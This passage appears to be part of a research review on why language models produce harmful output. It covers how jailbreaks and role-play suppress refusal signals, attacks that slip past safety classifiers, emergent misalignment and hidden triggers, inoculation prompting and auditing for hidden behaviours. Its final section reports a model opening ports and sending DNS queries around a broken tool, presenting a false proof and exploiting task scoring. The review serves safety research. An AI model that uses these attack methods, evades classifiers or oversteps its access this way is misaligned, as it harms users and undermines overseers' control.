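Arditi and colleagues' direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal, since harmful requests are also the ones that models refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish the two in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations a few tokens later, after the markers that separate the request from the model's answer.

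At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but after the markers that follow it, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, the activations grouped with those of harmless requests at the first position and with those of refused requests at the second. Leaving out the markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

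Pushing a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make it refuse harmless requests, so those refusals could not show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether it produces refusing words.

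The researchers could then test which signal an attack changes. Adversarial suffixes and ready-made jailbreak templates suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes reversed the harmfulness signal, so that the model represented a harmful request as harmless. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged, even with 400 training examples.

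The separation is not always clean. A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught every successful template attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 but only 53.5% of those on Qwen2. It caught 41.6% of successful persuasion attacks on Llama 2 and 75% on Qwen2. The cut-off for calling a request harmful was somewhat arbitrary, which may explain part of the variation. Even so, the results suggest that the same type of attack can leave recognition of harm intact in one model and remove it in another.

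Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the harm signal from the request to the start of the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured how far apart the two were in the model's activations, with role-play and without it. If $d_{\text{plain}}$ is the average difference without role-play and $d_{\text{role}}$ the average difference with it, their score is

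$$\rho = \frac{d_{\text{role}} \cdot d_{\text{plain}}}{\lVert d_{\text{plain}} \rVert^2}.$$

The score measures the difference along its usual direction, where 1 means it is as strong as usual and 0 means it has vanished. When role-play overturned a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes at that point restored refusal, which is good evidence that the weakening matters. The effects of the parts of a role-play prompt also depended on each other, so a persona or scenario that did little alone could be influential when combined with other parts.

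Attacks outside role-play follow other patterns. *HARC* (2026) compares three such attacks. Giving the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both signals. Using another language model to rewrite the prompt until it worked reversed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal was active. This last result is hard to explain with any simple account, because the model complied even though its activations before the answer looked like those of a refusal.

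In the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, too late to change its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result. When the researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, the activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so better the longer the answer had run. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

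### The first few tokens

The timing of recognition matters because safety training may mostly affect the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) illustrated this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* with base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. Llama-2 7B's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its answer with a short apology and refusal, the rate dropped to 2.1%. Gemma 7B's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal usually goes on refusing.

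A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing only its first few words. To see whether safety training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its base model at every position $k$ of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

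Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far and $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose each model can only refuse or comply. If the trained model refuses with probability 0.96 and the base model with probability 0.10, the divergence is about 2.05. If the probabilities a few tokens later are 0.50 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005. In the real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers placed more of a harmful answer in the trained models' turn.

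They attribute this to ordinary training, which gives a model little practice at recovering from a bad opening. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that learns to refuse at once rarely produces a bad opening that training could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so they teach the model little. The paper also argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, because harmful text inserted in the middle of an answer can have the same effect.

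This may be one reason Angell and colleagues found harmful answers to so many requests when they drew 10,000 samples for each. If a refusal depends on its first words, the model can fail to refuse just because it sampled different ones by chance, even without an attacker.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies forced openings in small Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). The refusal signal was spread over many directions, and pushing along the best single one never restored refusal under a strong attack. Chowdhury and colleagues could restore it under role-play, but they intervened before the answer began, whereas a forced opening takes effect after that point. This difference in timing may explain the different results. Small models may also behave differently from large ones.

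Qi and colleagues made safety training less shallow by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one in three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted forced openings better. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety questions, but only slightly on general questions. A large divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, but researchers have to test the model with attacks to learn whether the change makes it safer.

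*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) takes the shallow view further and concludes that current safety training is mostly superficial. The researchers switched off the neurons that Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B rely on for reasoning and found that the models' handling of safety questions did not depend on them. However, the study also found that telling harmful requests from harmless ones was much easier for these models than the reasoning task. A model may not need to reason about an obviously dangerous request, just as a person does not.

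### One jailbreak, step by step

The studies above average over many requests, while *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a single answer. The researchers used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model (patterns of activity that stand for concepts) contribute to each token it writes. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make that weapon. The model solved the puzzle, began to explain, and refused after one sentence.

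The graph suggested that the model did not represent the whole hidden word before writing it. Separate features each promoted part of the word, and the model never combined them internally, so it could not recognise the request as harmful at that stage. Even after writing the word, it did not connect the weapon with the instruction to make one. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for making that weapon at this point, the model could refuse immediately.

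The model recognized what was being asked once it had restated the request in its own words. The features for making the weapon then reached about 80% of the strength they had when someone asked for it directly. But the model had already started a sentence, and it had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at that point. A little later, it backed out in roughly 30% of completions. Once it had named a first ingredient, every plausible continuation stayed on the same subject until the end of the clause or sentence, when the model refused.

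The researchers tested whether the sentence break mattered by suppressing the features that mark a new sentence. The model kept complying, but only if the change could also affect attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Attribution graphs do not show how a model directs its attention, so they miss an important part of the process. They also do not explain why the refusal features stayed mostly inactive after the model had written the word. The researchers studied one partly effective jailbreak on one model, and they warn that it may not resemble others.

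Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company asks readers to treat as informal results, describes a failed version of the same attack. When the word was spelled out more openly, the model refused, but apparently not because it had recognised a request to make a weapon. It also refused a harmless question about detecting one, replying as if the user had asked how to build it. Here the pressure to stay grammatical favoured refusal, because once the model had begun to refuse, the sentence had to name something dangerous, and the model named the wrong thing. Neither refusal nor compliance therefore proves whether a model has understood a request and recognised any danger in it.

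### Knowing better and being deceived

When an attack weakens refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal in place, the model's failure resembles weakness of will. When persuasion reverses the signal or a disguise suppresses it, the model is closer to an agent who has been deceived. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the word puzzle had elements of both. The model at first did not recognize that the request was harmful, and then recognized it but did not act on this for part of a sentence.

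Watson holds that an evaluation must sometimes incline an agent to act to count as the agent's own. Pushing Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, so the signal affects that model's conduct. This gives some support to the comparison with weakness of will, though the effect was much smaller in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

But a weak-willed person has judged what they should do, whereas a harmfulness signal is at most a judgement about the request. A novelist can know that poisoning someone is harmful and still think it right to write the scene. A model in a role-play could likewise represent the topic as dangerous without representing its own answer as something its developers would oppose. Such an answer would not meet the definition of misalignment. To show misalignment, we would need evidence that the model represented its principals' intent, which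 none of these experiments measured.

A jailbroken model also lacks the kind of temptation that leads people to break promises. Someone who breaks a promise because it is cold outside prefers comfort to keeping their word, but when a model finishes a harmful sentence, the competing influence may be only its tendency to write grammatical text. A forced opening is even less like the human case, because somebody else chose the opening and wrote it in the model's turn. The nearest human equivalent may be a slip, as when someone starts a familiar phrase and finishes it before noticing that it is wrong.

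### The jailbreak tax

If an attack confuses a model, its answers should get worse. It is hard to check this with weapons instructions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave models an artificial ban on mathematics or biology questions with known answers, broke the ban with eight kinds of attack, and marked the results. They define the tax as the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

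$$\text{Tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the ban} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without the ban}}.$$

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not increase the tax.

Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of grade-school maths problems right. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt cut that accuracy by up to 91%, to about one correct answer in twelve. Attacks that used long runs of examples reduced it very little. Attacks that succeeded equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a success rate alone is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

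The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training by rewording maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs. Jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26% compared with its accuracy on problems about unicorns and other unusual but harmless things. Strange wording alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the loss.

Newer models lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic paper, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7% and still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every set. The losses were larger on questions that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals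 lost 40%.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared Llama models of three sizes. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which stronger models decode better. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

Their strongest attack targets Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that block harmful exchanges. On three Claude models protected this way, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. An exchange that the classifier lets through may still contain a refusal, so the rate of harmful answers may be lower. With only 25 prompts, the true rate of getting past the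 classifier could be about 89% even if every prompt succeeded. But a developer can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will be too confused to help.

How much capability a model loses when jailbroken also bears on attribution. If the model still gets nearly everything else right, general confusion is a poor explanation for its compliance. It may still have misjudged a fact that matters to whether it should comply, such as who is asking or whether the scene is fictional.

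### What a successful jailbreak proves

Some people think a jailbreak reveals what the policy contains, because the weights produced the answer and the results on shallow training suggest that much of the base model's harmful text can still be elicited after safety training. Others reply that a purpose-built input can elicit almost any behaviour. For example, if a model repeats a threat word for word because a user asked it to, that is evidence only that it can copy text.

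They are partly arguing about different quantities. For misuse, what matters is the highest $H(x)$ an attacker can reach, because attackers choose their inputs. A jailbreak doesn't measure the average $H(x)$ over ordinary use, which is what matters for how the model will behave unprompted. A developer can be responsible for fixing a model's vulnerability to misuse without having found any evidence that the model tends to cause harm unprompted.

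In the jailbreak tax experiments, the same kinds of attack that extract dangerous answers also got models to do arithmetic despite an artificial ban. The attacks showed that the models' refusals were weak, but not that the models had a suppressed disposition to do arithmetic. For the same reason, showing that a jailbroken model is disposed to do harm requires evidence that does not come from the request itself.

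Investigators could start with the effort an attack takes, since a long enough search will succeed against almost any model. Users will find the behaviour by accident if one in ten ordinary rewordings produces it, but probably not if finding it takes a long automated search. The amount of harmful content the attacker supplied also matters. The output is weaker evidence about the model when the prompt contained most of the answer than when the model added a detailed plan to a short request.

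Investigators could then test whether the harm spreads to unrelated prompts. An attack that works on many harmful requests exploits a general weakness in refusal, but this does not show that the model seeks harm. To test for that, investigators should keep the attack text and replace the harmful request with an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug or summarising a report. If the model causes harm nobody requested, that would suggest a masked disposition, whereas doing the task properly would suggest mere readiness to comply. Zhu and colleagues' results slightly favour readiness to comply, because jailbroken Opus 4.6 mostly answered science questions correctly instead of misleading the person asking. However, exam questions offer few opportunities for sabotage, and the researchers weren't looking for it.

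Harmful behavior that persists after an attack is harder to interpret. Clearing the whole context removes any prompt attack, so a more informative test is to delete only the attack text, keep the harmful answer in the conversation, and give the model a new task. The model might still behave badly only because it is continuing the text in its own turn. To check, investigators could put the same harmful answer into the context of a model that was never attacked. If both models behave badly at the same rate, the persistence comes from the text, as with a forced opening.

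*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes tests for models jailbroken by retraining, which investigators could also apply to prompt attacks. One is to ask the model whether a request breaks its rules. Another is to prompt it to reflect on safety and see whether it refuses again. If the model still identifies the violation and refuses after the reminder, the attack has probably weakened refusal without teaching the model that the request is acceptable.

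The effort an attack takes can be misleading if someone has trained the model to misbehave whenever it sees a particular phrase. The attack takes no effort for the person who knows the phrase, but an evaluator might search for years without finding it.

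## Harmful behaviour learned behind a trigger

A model can acquire a trigger without anyone planting one. If the bad examples in its training data share some feature that the good examples lack, training can produce a model that behaves well almost everywhere and badly when that feature appears. The resulting harm is evidence about the policy, because a prompt with that feature works only because of what the model learned. An evaluator who found the behaviour might miss this if the prompt looked odd, and wrongly attribute the harm to an attack.

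### Narrow training, broad harm

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming requests. The code in the answers had security flaws that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The name describes how judges rate the answers and does not imply evidence that the model represents them as contrary to its principals' intent.

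Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of control models. One set learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same flawed code, but the users in the examples requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither set became broadly harmful on the standard questions. Since the second set was trained on the same flawed code, the code alone cannot explain the effect. The researchers suggested that an assistant looks malicious when it slips flaws into someone's program, but not when it writes them for a class.

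The reason the harm spreads so far is less clear. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) proposed that the training rewards malicious code but does nothing to keep the model well behaved elsewhere. A model that becomes malicious in general and one that is malicious only when programming both fit such data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that the general solution is more stable and fits the data more closely.

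*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) hypothesises instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. However, Evans reported that the effect also appears in models that have not been trained on human preferences. Those models have less alignment to lose, so erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Inoculation prompting

The classroom control suggests a way to make bad training data less dangerous. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behaviour, and leave it out when they deploy the model. For example, Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt of every insecure-code example. An assistant that obeyed this instruction would write bad code, so the model can fit the examples by following the instruction, without changing how it behaves when the instruction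 is absent.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. The tests did not include the instruction used in training, which would also be absent in ordinary use. Dubiński and colleagues also report that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

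A good result on such a test may mean that the instruction prevented the model from acquiring a harmful tendency, or that the model acquired one and learned to show it only when the instruction is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a 2026 forum post, argues that researchers can misread their results if they do not control for differences between training and test prompts. Models often learn to show a behaviour only when some pattern from the training data is present, so a test without that pattern can miss a behaviour the model still has.

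### Clean models and familiar cues

Dubiński and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour after three treatments that developers might use against emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and reframing the bad behaviour as acceptable. They mostly used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They asked each model eight open questions from the original study, 100 times each, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored the answers, and the researchers counted coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment as misaligned. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data.

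To test the effect of diluting the insecure code, researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The prompt did not mention security or ask for anything harmful.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
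| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the cue was a note saying that the user was preparing class materials for a legitimate purpose. Without the note, the GPT-4.1 models appeared aligned, like the models that Betley and colleagues trained on this dataset. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned under the classroom prompt.

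Dilution probably has this result because the good examples are ordinary conversations with no code templates. A model that had become malicious in general would do badly on them, so training on them pushes it back, but a model that is malicious only around code templates fits both halves of the data. When a code template is present, the model doesn't just write bad code but gives harmful answers on many subjects, much as it would have without dilution.

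On some questions, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then fell as that share increased. Extra training runs confirmed that this was not noise.

Training on recipes instead of code gave a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

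Training on good data afterwards worked much better than dilution. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, GPT-4o models that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it. With 800 answers from each of three models, that is roughly ten misaligned answers with the prompt and one without it. The paper treats this as a further case of hidden misalignment, which seems fair, but a developer would also want to know how much the extra training helped.

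### Harmless prompts that bring the behaviour back

The inoculation experiments compared more system prompts. The researchers trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and tested them with eight settings:

- no system prompt
- the training instruction itself
- a description of a helpful, harmless, honest and safe assistant
- a statement that the model need not follow any rules
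- a statement that the conversation has no restrictions
- a description of a maximally truth-seeking AI
- a description of a truthful assistant
- an instruction to speak plainly without worrying about offending the politically correct

Up to 31% of these models' answers were misaligned. Misalignment under the training instruction proves little, since that is an instruction to be malicious. Misalignment under prompts that don't call for malice is more informative. The truth-seeking prompt, for example, also produced substantial misalignment, and the instruction to speak plainly had an especially strong effect. These prompts did not produce misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code, so their wording cannot be the whole cause.

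Every inoculated training example had a system prompt and the standard test had none, so the mere presence of a system prompt may be part of the trigger. The model would still have learned this trigger, but it would be much cruder than the idea of truthfulness.

Another dataset shows how hard it can be to guess a trigger. It contained 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary ones, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. Some also did so when told to be funny while role-playing, or even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The rates varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one of these prompts. A second inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, with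 only close paraphrases of the prompt setting off the behaviour.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* may explain some of these odd matches. It finds that a prompt is more likely to bring a behaviour back if it puts the model into internal states like those the inoculation prompt produces. Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring it back. Evaluators who know the inoculation prompt and can read the model's activations could use this similarity in internal states to choose which prompts to test.

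Inoculation leaves less misalignment behind when the model writes its own training examples or when the examples include a chain of thought. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so. When another model had written the examples, repeating the instruction led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers to the eight unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written the examples itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts that merely resembled the instruction had no effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training instruction was 3.1% when the examples included a chain of thought and 6.3% when it was removed. Anthropic's training uses both the model's own outputs and its reasoning, which may be one reason its results look better than these.

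A larger test can still miss the behaviour if it lacks the cue that triggers it. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' models, safety training on chat removed misaligned behaviour from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests of agents. Anthropic finds this kind of context-dependent misalignment hard to rule out in its own models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how well auditors find hidden behaviour when they know it exists. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and taught them not to confess. Some behaviours appeared in many answers and others only in specific contexts. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could question each model at length and then make ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool,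 which wrote and ran many varied text prompts, raised this to 58.0%, but its advantage largely disappeared on the models they had made hardest to audit. A stronger investigator might do better, but an audit that finds no hidden behaviour is still weak evidence that the model has none.

### General damage from training

The models in these experiments might also misbehave because fine-tuning damaged them. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two innocuous but unusual datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one with scatological themes. Neither dataset showed an assistant harming anyone, yet judges rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned. Some of the effect in other studies may therefore occur because training pushes a model far from the text it normally produces and weakens its safety training, regardless of whether the data shows harmful behaviour.

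These figures suggest subtracting a baseline from the measured rate of misaligned answers. If a model trained on bad advice gave 20% misaligned answers and the same model trained on odd but harmless text gave 5%, only about 15 percentage points would be due to the advice being bad. 5.88% is not the right baseline for GPT-4.1, because the models and the scoring differ. The judge might also flag some answers from a Llama model with no extra training, so less than 5.88% would be damage from the training. But the 7.1% for the classroom dataset is close enough to this range that a baseline for the same model and questions would be valuable.

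General damage to the model is a poor explanation for the pattern that Dubiński and colleagues found. A damaged model should give some bad answers to ordinary questions, but theirs gave almost none until the cue appeared. The recipe model and the model with 10,000 examples of later training also scored about as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. Models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers under the classroom prompt. However, secure code is a familiar kind of text, so that control cannot show what strange but harmless training would do. A stricter control would train a model on odd, harmless answers in the same code templates, mixed with the same conversations, and test it with the same cue.

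Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide broader evidence that the content of the answers matters. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data and measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

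$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

If a model deceived people in 20% of answers before training and 60% after, $\Delta$ would be 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. For the four behaviours most easily confused with a loss of knowledge, such as hallucination, bad answers raised the score by 0.261 on average, while good answers to the same prompts changed it by −0.023. The two groups' general abilities differed by only 1.5 percentage points, which seems too little to explain the gap. But these controls also omit the unusual text that Gupta and colleagues used.

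The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Domingues and colleagues warn that Qwen's low score may reflect their training method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. They also found that the eight standard questions can miss changes in behaviour that need no trigger. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

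### Telling a learned trigger from an outside attack

The most direct test is to find out where the link between the trigger and the harmful behaviour came from. Investigators can give the same prompt to the model as it was before fine-tuning and to a version fine-tuned on good answers. If only the suspect model gives a harmful response, its training created the link. A jailbreak that exploits a general weakness in refusal should often work on the earlier version too. Developers can also search the training data for the trigger. Outsiders usually have neither the data nor the earlier version, so they can only check whether the prompt works on unrelated models. This is weaker evidence because many jailbreaks are also specific to one model.

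The more natural the trigger, the more harm to expect without an attacker. People ask for Python strings and mention fishing trips for ordinary reasons, so those cues contribute to $\bar H_{\text{use}}$. Suppose one input in 100 carries a cue that produces harm 31.2% of the time, and the rest produce none. The average is about 0.3%, and an evaluator would need about 960 randomly chosen inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. The real figure for code templates is probably lower, since the eight test questions invite strange opinions and most programming requests don't. An unnatural trigger, such as a meaningless string that someone planted, might never appear by accident. The model's learned response to it would still be part of the policy, so a trigger's naturalness doesn't show whether the harm comes from the policy or from the conditions.

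Investigators can also check how specific the effect is, both in which prompts cause it and in what harm results. Jailbreaks typically produce the harm that the attacker requested. The bored user on the fishing trip requested none, so a harmful reply there points to something the model learned. Investigators can also reverse the prompt's meaning. An attack that works by persuading the model should then fail, but the Hitler persona sometimes appeared even when the prompt included an instruction against unexpected characters, so the prompt was acting as a cue regardless of its instructions. If many unrelated odd prompts produce harm just as often, general damage or weak refusal is a better explanation than a trigger.

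These tests can disagree when an outsider has slipped poisoned examples into the training data. The cause is an attack, but it happened during training, and the finished policy will misbehave for anyone who supplies the trigger. Blocking a known trigger phrase may not stop paraphrases of it from working. Further training may not remove the behaviour either. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully in response to hidden triggers, and the behaviour survived later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

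## Faults, long sessions and other degraded operation

A model can also produce harmful output in degraded operation, when something about the run is impaired even though nobody has attacked the model or tampered with its training data. The software may have a bug, a tool may return nothing, or the session may have gone on too long.

| Fault | What goes wrong | How an evaluator could detect it |
|---|---|---|
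| Serving error | Software or hardware computes or samples tokens wrongly | Replay the same input on a build known to work |
| Compressed weights | Rounding the weights to save memory alters the policy | Run the same tests on the full and compressed versions |
| Repetition loop | The model keeps repeating a step or an answer | Restart the run many times from just before the first repeat |
| Corrupted tool | A tool returns empty, false or outdated results | Compare its output with the real files, then rerun with the tool working |
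| Overlong context | The model relies on its earlier errors or loses track of the task | Give it the same information in one fresh prompt |
| Changed system instructions | The developer's standing instructions differ from the ones it tested | Compare the recorded prompt with the approved one, then swap them |

Of these faults, only serving errors and compressed weights change anything besides the model's input. Compression creates a slightly different policy. If it rounds weights to one decimal place, for instance, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1, and the change affects every run. Companies that host open models may compress them without telling users, so a harmful answer from such a host is weaker evidence about the original model.

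### Serving errors

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer contexts. Another gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit, so replies to English prompts sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

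The third bug affected how the software chose tokens. Anthropic's chips did some calculations with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, so two operations could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. When engineers fixed the mismatch, they removed an older workaround and exposed a deeper fault in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. That operation sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on details such as how many requests the chips handled together and whether debugging tools were on.

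A fault like this could matter for safety. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.96 and the first token of a compliant answer 0.04. If the software drops the most probable token, the model always starts to comply, although its weights strongly favour refusal. This example is hypothetical, since the symptoms Anthropic lists are errors, not harmful answers.

An evaluator can test for a fault by replaying the input on a working build, but one harmless replay proves little. The evaluator also needs to reproduce the harm on the suspect servers, which can be difficult if the fault is intermittent. The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so someone resending a request at random would have needed about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching a misconfigured server. But a user whose first message went to a misconfigured server was likely to have later messages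 sent there too, and could see repeated failures that nobody else could reproduce.

A developer can also calculate how likely a working build is to produce the recorded text. Anthropic typically samples only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. If a recorded token lies far outside that group, a working build would not have chosen it. This check would miss the hypothetical dropped refusal, because a working build would also choose the compliant token 4% of the time. To detect that fault, the developer would have to notice that the model was complying far too often across many requests.

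Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. The company now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Broken tools and repetition loops

A broken tool can make a model look much more suspicious than it is. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a run in which the model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times. Its workarounds included writing results as file names, opening network ports and sending data through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses.

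The full transcript suggests that the model made the DNS queries to get around a broken tool. Its first dozen commands failed silently, and it commented in its code, "This is getting desperate". A security team that saw only the queries might instead suspect an attempt to smuggle data out. Investigators could confirm the broken-tool explanation by repairing the tool and rerunning the task. The run would still be informative about the policy, because an agent that responds to a broken tool by trying increasingly strange channels could do damage on a network where those channels are forbidden, even if it is only trying to answer a question.

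In another run, Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. It settled on a trivial special case, went over that approach 56 times and then confidently presented an incorrect proof. Anthropic tracked directions in the model's activations that correspond to emotion concepts, and found that activity along the "desperate" direction rose as attempts failed. In some other runs, activity along such directions rose before the model did something undesirable, such as exploiting a flaw in how its task was scored. Desperation may have contributed to this behaviour, but a very hard task could also cause both the activity and the behaviour. Researchers could separate the two explanations by suppressing the direction and checking whether the model still cheats.

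### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a stranger loop, from a training problem about the area of a triangle. The model reached the equation $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, which gives $S = 24$, but wrote that the answer was 48. It corrected itself, writing in capital letters that the answer was 24, then wrote 48 again. After several more attempts, it wrote "I think a demon has possessed me" and blamed its fingers. It then derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

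The answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had been rewarded for answering 48. Anthropic thinks the model memorised that number while remaining able to work out the correct one. In support of this, an attribution graph traced the written 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Applied to a token in the problem statement, it produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

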